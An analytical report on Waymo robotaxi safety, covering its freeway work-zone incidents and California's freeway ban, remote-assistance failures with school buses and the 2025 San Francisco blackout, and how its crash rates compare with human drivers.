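On November 6, the day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars slow traffic in every lane, often by weaving across the road with their lights flashing, while someone clears debris or a crew sets up ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, and Potter reports that video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

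Only the behaviour of the patrol cars marks a traffic break. There are no cones, and the road beyond is empty. Human drivers recognize the flashing lights and weaving as an order to stay behind, and they see everyone else obeying it. In almost any other situation, it would make sense to pass a slow, weaving vehicle when the road past it was clear. Waymo has not explained why its car tried to pass. The June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have applied here.

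The officers were trying to control the car but had very few ways to do it. Human drivers obey a traffic break because they understand it and expect trouble if they ignore it. The car didn't respond to the signal, so an officer had to block it with a patrol car, at some risk to everyone involved.

Under rules California announced in 2026, emergency officials can also send a company an electronic request to keep its cars out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should work well for a large fire or an all-night closure, but it is much too slow for a traffic break, since a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes.

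### When an officer disappears from view

Waymo also recalled its software because of how it responds to people directing traffic by hand at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

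If so, the car seems to have treated the order as over once it could no longer see the person who gave it. A human driver told to wait will keep waiting when a bus passes between them and the officer. Uber's software in Tempe failed in a related way when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of Waymo's cars, which also failed to follow an instruction for long enough when they stopped for school buses but set off again too soon.

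Waymo finished updating the software for hand signals on November 6, about two weeks before it announced the recall. Remembering an instruction for longer is probably simpler than interpreting a work zone, but the software still has to determine when to stop obeying an officer who has walked away.

### California's order and Waymo's reply

On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said their freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May 18 incidents (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The attempt to pass the traffic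 break also contributed to the decision.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets. The DMV's 2023 action against Cruise was broader and took all of that company's driverless cars off California's roads.

The order became public on November 17, and Waymo said it had paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo pointed out that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated". In earlier disputes it has also cited its overall record, including an estimate that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

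The lack of injuries is reassuring but limited evidence of safety. With no injuries in 24 independent incursions, the risk of injury per incursion could still be as high as about 12 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. These incursions were not independent, since several cars entered on the same days, so the evidence is weaker still. A good overall record doesn't settle the matter, because it mostly reflects ordinary driving, and a car that is very safe on average can still be dangerous in a work zone.

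Waymo's better argument is that some passengers will instead take a human-driven car on the same freeway, and human drivers crash in work zones too. If Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways overall, the ban could lead to more injuries than it prevents. But nobody has published freeway driving figures that would show this, and road workers never agreed to share their closed lane with a car that might misread the cones. After two rounds of corrections failed, an order limited to freeways seems reasonable.

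### What Waymo must show before it returns

Waymo must give the California DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the state's freeways. The DMV has set no deadline and has not said publicly how much evidence it requires.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so people are again doing the job Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe. Ordinary test driving will produce evidence slowly. The recall over closed freeway lanes, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. If the autumn's 11 incidents had been spread evenly across them, 100 test cars driving in the same way would have one about every five months. Waymo can speed this up by sending cars to known closures or simulating them, but those tests will mostly cover the kinds of closure it already knows about.

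Waymo filed that recall on November 19, describing "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving there. According to Rivers, the company had no final fix as of November 30 and was relying on keeping its cars off freeways. The cars do not appear to have returned to freeways by early December.

Waymo had used the same kind of temporary remedy for flooded roads, another condition that its cars rarely meet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. In May, its cars still ran into floodwater in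 Atlanta. FOX Business cites a local report that one had to be recovered, and Waymo said that a handful of others were held up. A freeway ban is easier to enforce because a map shows where every freeway is, but can't show in advance where a sudden storm will flood the road.

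## Waymo's remote helpers: school buses and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote assistants are the closest thing its taxis have to human supervisors, but they deal with a car only when it requests help. This arrangement has failed in at least two ways. In Austin, an assistant gave a car a wrong answer about a school bus. In San Francisco, so many cars requested help at once that the assistants could not keep up.

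### How a request for help works

In remote assistance, a person sends a car information or advice from a distance. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a video link. Aurora's remote staff advise its driverless trucks much as dispatchers advise human truckers, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Aurora was one of seven companies that answered questions from US senator Edward Markey in early 2026, and Waymo's letter to Markey describes its own system.

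The car's software sends a request for help when it encounters something ambiguous. It may send one as an extra check even if it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system passes the request to an available helper whom the company has certified for that type of question. The software stays in control of the car while it waits, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before a helper answers.

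At Zoox, another robotaxi company, helpers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the car plans to do next. Waymo's helpers must also see images from the car, since some questions are about what is in front of it. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is clean or empty. For harder tasks, the helper can suggest a path around an obstacle. The software compares the suggestion with what the sensors detect, and can delay or refuse it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride through it. Once the request is settled, the helper returns to a shared pool and waits for a request from another car.

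Waymo's software can overrule its remote helpers, whereas the driver of a Level 2 car can overrule the software. The helpers also aren't watching the cars, so they can't spot a problem and step in. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving and that the cars' requests to helpers are not meant to help them avoid collisions.

As a small exception, specially trained staff can prompt a car that has stopped partly in a fast lane to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

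A Waymo car is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, even if no helper has confirmed it. A similar rule contributed to the accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, however, a Waymo car that hit a child stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. A helper in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

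### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one helper for about every 43 cars. About half the helpers work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Only US staff handle collisions and deal with the police.

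A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. The helper also has to look at the scene and reply. Waymo puts the average total at "a matter of seconds" and gives no worst case.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says the raw number of requests would reveal little because the cars resolve most of them alone. Human Progress argues that the staffing figures already show the cars handle the vast majority of situations themselves.

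The figures rule out the idea that people are secretly driving the cars, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a car needs help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could give 1.4 million answers. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so the staffing would allow an answer about every three miles. Only Waymo knows the true rate, but it is probably far lower, because helpers who were always busy could not respond within seconds.

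Markey's office also worries about signal delays. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a safe limit for remote assistance. Waymo seems right that delay matters less for assistance than for remote driving, because the car keeps driving itself and an extra tenth of a second is small compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene.

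The office also complains that helpers in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules. The complaint is reasonable, since the rules for things like school buses differ between countries, but it does not explain the best-documented mistake by a Waymo helper, who was in Michigan.

### The school-bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a bus while children were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

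By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, five of these came after Waymo assured the district it had fixed the software. In one case, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

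The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses picked up and dropped off children. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo would comply. At 7:55 one January morning, a Waymo car still drove past a bus that was picking up students.

According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the company had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This makes sense when a bus is trying to pull out. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking the bus, and drove on past its flashing lights to clear the way.

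Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and had updated every affected car by November 17. The company decided in December to formally recall 3,067 vehicles, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

But Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential.

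The fix may still have helped. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA's investigation stayed open for almost a year after it. If, for instance, 60 percent of the incidents came after the fix but were spread across four times as many school days, the daily rate would have fallen by more than half. Waymo also says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

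### A wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause from the recalled fault. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes that incident, which happened in Austin on January 12. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

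Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before a helper in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

A helper gave a car wrong information, and the car then drove on illegally. The helper had only answered a question about the bus, and the software used that answer to determine that the car could go. The NTSB is still investigating and has not said why the helper gave the wrong answer. Markey's office wondered whether the helper lacked a US licence or had received outdated images over a slow connection. Both seem unlikely, because the helper was in Michigan and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed it.

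The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could answer either. It also leaves out what the car will do next. Someone asked "Is it safe and legal to drive past this bus?" would have a reason to look for children and stop arms. The helper also had not been following the drive, so they had to make sense of an unfamiliar street from the car's images. An out-of-the-loop driver faces a similar task after a takeover request, but the helper had less reason to feel in danger. Waymo measures its helpers on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage quick answers, though there is no evidence that it did here.

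The car behaved correctly until a remote helper gave it a wrong answer. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it did not reject this answer. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because it could not determine the answer reliably itself.

The car could still weigh the helper's answer against its own evidence. Suppose the software estimates a 90 percent chance that the signals are on, and helpers get such questions wrong 2 percent of the time. In 1,000 cases like this, the signals would be on in 900, and helpers would wrongly say "No" in 18 of those. The signals would be off in the other 100, and helpers would correctly say "No" in 98. So after a "No", there would still be an 18 in 116 chance, about 16 percent, that the signals were on. That is far too high to justify driving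 past when waiting would take perhaps half a minute. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's software may already do something similar, but a car that simply accepts the answer relies too much on a person, which is a kind of automation bias in reverse.

A second helper could also check any answer that would let a car pass a bus. This would catch random slips, but not mistakes caused by a bad camera angle or a confusing question, because both helpers would see the same thing.

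The other five vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles with human drivers. But Waymo can correct a badly worded question for its whole fleet at once, so it has less excuse for leaving it in place. The NTSB is also investigating a January 14 incident involving a bus on a special-needs route and a March 25 incident described in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

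### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Waymo cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked junctions. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that the company suspended its service until Sunday evening.

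The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a helper first. Stanford CIS quotes Waymo as saying that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and then a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

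Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on traffic lights that had lost power. This is plausible because police had to direct traffic at some junctions and the city advised people to stay at home. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, was still concerned by the scale of the disruption. He told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop when their software's confidence is low.

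### When requests outnumber helpers

Suppose cars send λ requests a minute to c helpers, each of whom can handle μ requests a minute. If λ is greater than the helpers' combined capacity, cμ, the backlog grows by λ − cμ requests a minute.

Thirty helpers who can each handle two requests a minute can handle at most 60 a minute between them. If 57 requests arrive each minute, the helpers are busy 95 percent of the time, but the average wait is only about 14 seconds, under the standard assumption that arrivals and handling times vary randomly. A company can therefore run very close to the limit while its cars still get answers quickly.

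Now suppose that 800 cars are driving through a blackout, and that each one sends a request every eight minutes on average and stands still until it gets an answer. At first, 100 requests arrive every minute and the backlog grows by 40 a minute. The growth then slows, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests:

| Minutes since the blackout began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request (minutes) |
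|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 230 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 290 | 4.9 |
| Eventually | 320 | 5.3 |

The backlog stops growing when 480 cars are still moving, because they send 60 requests a minute, which is all the helpers can handle. The other 320 cars, or 40 percent of the fleet, are stopped in the street waiting for help. In reality it would probably be worse, because each waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it.

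These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly waits grow once requests exceed what the helpers can handle. If the cars sent requests half as often, only 50 would arrive each minute and there would be almost no wait. Doubling the number of helpers would also work, but that is hard to do during a blackout.

One helper can normally serve dozens of cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time. In a blackout, many need it at once, because every car in the area meets dark signals and runs the same software with the same threshold for requesting confirmation. Their requests all go to the same pool of people. Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city, time of day and expected mileage, which works for an ordinary Saturday but would not predict a substation fire. Since the helpers serve several cities, a surge in San Francisco could also delay answers to cars in Phoenix.

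Human drivers also handle dark signals badly. Some hesitate and others drive straight through. But each decides separately instead of waiting for the same 30 people, so a nervous driver at one junction doesn't make a driver across town take longer to decide, although both can get stuck in the same traffic jam.

Waymo told Markey that its cars drive safely without a helper's answer. Even if each car does, the fleet may still need helpers. A car waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out may be in little danger itself, but hundreds of waiting cars can block an ambulance.

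### What Waymo changed

During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in batches. It promised a software update that would let the cars cross junctions with dead traffic lights "more decisively", better emergency procedures, and new training for first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

Cars that cross more decisively presumably request confirmation less often, which lowers λ. This is probably the right change for dark signals, since treating them as four-way stops is a simple rule and the cars had already crossed thousands of them. But it removes some human checks, and it is unclear how many of the 7,000 crossings involved one. It may also do little to reduce the next surge in requests if that has another cause, such as an earthquake or a flood.

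Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are, and can call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available for rides. Waymo can also add staff and move work between centres. Reducing the number of cars lowers the helpers' workload whatever caused it to rise, but only gradually, because cars already carrying passengers still have to finish their trips or find somewhere to stop.

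### Rules on remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said in March that he would soon introduce a bill covering where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report. The reporting rules would probably be the most useful, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has enough helpers without knowing how many requests its cars send.

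California regulates how companies train remote staff, and Zoox says its training meets those requirements. New rules in Texas require driverless fleets to have licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to license companies that run cars with nobody in charge on board. A licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. It could have to do more than wait for a car to request help, but the details depend on regulations not yet in force.

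China used to require about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 helpers on duty in February 2026 instead of 70. A staff that size could probably have handled the surge in San Francisco, at great expense, but would not have made the question about the school bus any clearer.

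## What crash statistics show about machine and human drivers

An investigation can show why one car crashed, but to learn whether automated cars crash more often than human drivers, researchers need to know how far the cars drove and how often people crash in similar conditions. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for this comparison, so most of the evidence on driverless cars is about Waymo.

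Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Its cars had about 180, or 82 percent fewer. They had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

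### Estimating how often people would have crashed

The count of Waymo's injury crashes is fairly reliable, because the Standing General Order requires the company to report them. The figure for human drivers takes more work to calculate. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.

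The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts only its own cars' miles, so the per-driver rate is the fair comparison. Counting vehicles raises the national human rate for 2022 from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing that figure with Waymo's rate would make people look much safer than they are.

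NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police figure for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its cars still had 82 percent fewer of those than human drivers did.

The last adjustment is for place. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a study by Waymo employees, divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and worked out the human crash rate in each. They then weighted the cells by how much Waymo drove in them:

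Benchmark = Σ(mₛ × λₛ) ÷ Σmₛ

Here λₛ is the human crash rate in cell s and mₛ is the number of miles Waymo drove there. Suppose people have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3.5, but the benchmark for a taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown is 6.5.

In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It doesn't always favour Waymo, because the same method lowered the benchmark when the company's first San Francisco cars drove mostly in the quieter Sunset district. The rate in any one cell is rough because the traffic data lack counts for many local roads.

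Waymo does not adjust its comparison for time of day, because the mileage data rarely include it. This probably makes its cars look slightly worse. Chen and colleagues found that Waymo's cars did 40.5 percent of their San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent for general traffic in 2016. Adjusting for this would have raised the benchmark for injury crashes there by about 5 percent.

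The results by area, in injury crashes per million miles, are:

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Removing both the correction for unreported crashes and the 2024 adjustment for location would cut San Francisco's human benchmark to about 3.3, and Waymo's rate would still be 80 percent lower. But the human benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate does, so the overall percentage could change just because Waymo did more of its driving in San Francisco and less in Phoenix.

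### Studies by Waymo and by others

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote most of the peer-reviewed research behind these figures. Kusano and colleagues' first comparison, published in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended it to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. Waymo publishes the underlying crash lists and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

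The most useful outside check comes from IIHS. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each automated-car crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report.

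Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own estimate.

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a written standard to the same kind of reports, and classed 26.8 percent as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6 percent. If IIHS had undercounted Waymo's crashes by that proportion, the true rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, still 61 percent below the human rate.

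Waymo and IIHS disagree most about Austin and San Francisco. In Austin, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 4 percent higher than human drivers', though from a small sample, while Waymo reports an injury-crash rate 84 percent lower. In San Francisco, IIHS's figure is 35 percent lower and Waymo's is 90 percent lower. The San Francisco gap may exist partly because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without adjusting for how much of Waymo's driving was in its busiest parts. Some California police agencies also leave out many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers look safer.

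IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its study relied on the company's mileage figures and crash descriptions and did not cover other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by J. J. Chen and S. E. Shladover, compared early driverless cars in San Francisco. Waymo's had 14.1 crashes per million miles, slightly fewer than Uber's human drivers at 15.5, while Cruise's had about 60. These rates are rough because Waymo's and Cruise's driverless fleets had each driven a million miles or less, and both companies had to report even very minor contacts. Still, the gap between Waymo and Cruise is a good reason not to apply Waymo's record to Tesla or Zoox.

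### Criticisms of the comparison

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Koopman makes this point in Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), noting that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes happened in empty cars. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 44 percent when the driverless car was occupied and 14 percent when it was empty.

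Trips without occupants lower Waymo's injury rate, but not by enough to explain the results. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those in occupied cars, its injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the benchmark. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is just as large.

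A second criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Comparing robotaxis with the average driver is the right way to decide whether they reduce injuries overall, but a careful driver can't use that comparison to judge whether riding in a Waymo would be safer than driving.

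Waymo's cars are also newer than most. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving 2018 to 2021 models, so the age of the cars seems to explain very little of the difference.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre, told Zipper that it is unfair to compare Waymo's mostly slow city driving with human driving that includes highways. This is a good objection to using national averages, but it doesn't undermine the main result, because Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways, where they repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026.

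Software updates are a more serious concern. Koopman thinks companies should restart their crash statistics after each major update, since a bad one could make the cars suddenly dangerous. Waymo says it tests every release and that splitting the mileage would leave too little data in each part. The average reduction in crashes has been stable so far. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2024, against 78 expected. That is a reduction of 83 percent, close to the latest overall figure. But a stable average only shows that no past update did widespread harm. For example, the August 2025 change that led cars to pass school buses barely affected it.

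Mary Cummings, the expert witness in *Benavides v. Tesla*, argues that safety claims should include how much help the cars get from people. The crash rates include any benefit from remote assistants, so they can't show how safe the cars would be if those assistants were overloaded.

Zipper's broadest objection is that pleasant, convenient robotaxis will increase driving, and with it the number of crashes. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to offset the safety benefit. Waymo seems to understate its case. At 18 percent of the human injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel out the benefit. But trips that replace walking or a bus ride add car crashes without preventing any.

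### What the data can say about deaths

The comparison is much weaker for deaths because they are rare. US drivers have had roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*.

If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is λ per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without one is e^(−λm). This chance falls to 5 percent when λm is about 3, so after m miles without a fatal crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is 3/m. To get that limit down to a human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive 250 million miles without a fatal crash.

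Waymo has driven further than that, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. Zipper reports two by the time Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, one of them a seven-car crash in San Francisco and the other in Tempe. Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Each fatal crash increases the distance needed:

| Fatal crashes | Upper limit on expected number | Miles needed to match 1.2 per 100 million |
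|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

Waymo's two crashes in 127 million miles give a rate of 1.6 per 100 million miles, with an upper limit of 5.0. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this rate was worse than that of average American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. Waymo's raw rate is worse, but two crashes are far too few to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than those drivers.

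Raifman's comparison also counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes for Waymo but deaths for human drivers. If the average fatal crash involves 1.5 vehicles, a human rate of 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles becomes 1.8 vehicles, slightly above Waymo's 1.6. The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo had driven little or not at all.

Waymo caused no fatal crashes in 127 million miles, but the upper limit on its rate of causing them is still 2.4 per 100 million miles. The human rate must also count only drivers at fault, since many drivers in fatal crashes did nothing wrong. If half of the 1.8 vehicles involved per 100 million miles were at fault, the human rate would be 0.9, and Waymo would need to drive about 330 million miles without causing a fatal crash to bring its upper limit down to that rate. Fault is also harder to establish than involvement. A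 car that stops abruptly and is hit from behind may not be legally responsible, but a different car might have avoided the crash.

Zipper's count ends in January 2026. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries but says it hasn't driven far enough to compare them separately. The 95 percent reduction in that combined figure is encouraging because many of the same things cause serious injuries and deaths, but it is only indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo requires passengers to wear seat belts, but Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to do so, which would make some crashes deadlier.

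More driving will make it easier to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Its fleet has since grown quickly. Waymo (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, and it drove roughly 50 million more in the next three months.

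Even at that pace, it may take years to learn whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate of 1.2, the chance of showing that it was lower would be about 60 percent with 1 billion miles of driving and 84 percent with 2 billion. Koopman more recently estimated that a clear comparison would also take about 2 billion miles.

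### Crash types and rare situations

An average can also hide differences between situations. A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang summarizes, matched 2,100 accidents involving automated cars with 35,113 involving human drivers. In most situations, accidents were less likely with automation than with human drivers, but they were 1.98 times as likely when the car was turning and 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk.

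These results are now of mostly historical interest. The study mixed driverless cars with cars that had driver assistance, and used accident reports without the mileage driven in each condition. Newer data on driverless cars point the other way on turning, or at least on crashes at intersections. Waymo's figures for injury crashes by type are:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
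|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle hits rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, which lets it cover every company that files reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This doesn't directly contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding, who asked a different question and grouped all turns together. The result depends on how well the language model sorted the crashes, and Jang could not confirm it in some of the checks that didn't use the model. The finding that driverless cars have relatively few single-vehicle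 crashes has stronger support.

The dawn and dusk result is harder to check, because Waymo doesn't publish crash rates by time of day. Robotaxis do a larger share of their driving in the early morning and late afternoon than other cars do. In San Francisco, Waymo's share was twice as large as ordinary traffic's between 3 and 6 a.m., and 1.4 times as large between 3:30 and 6:30 p.m. These driving hours might explain some of the fivefold difference, but not most of it.

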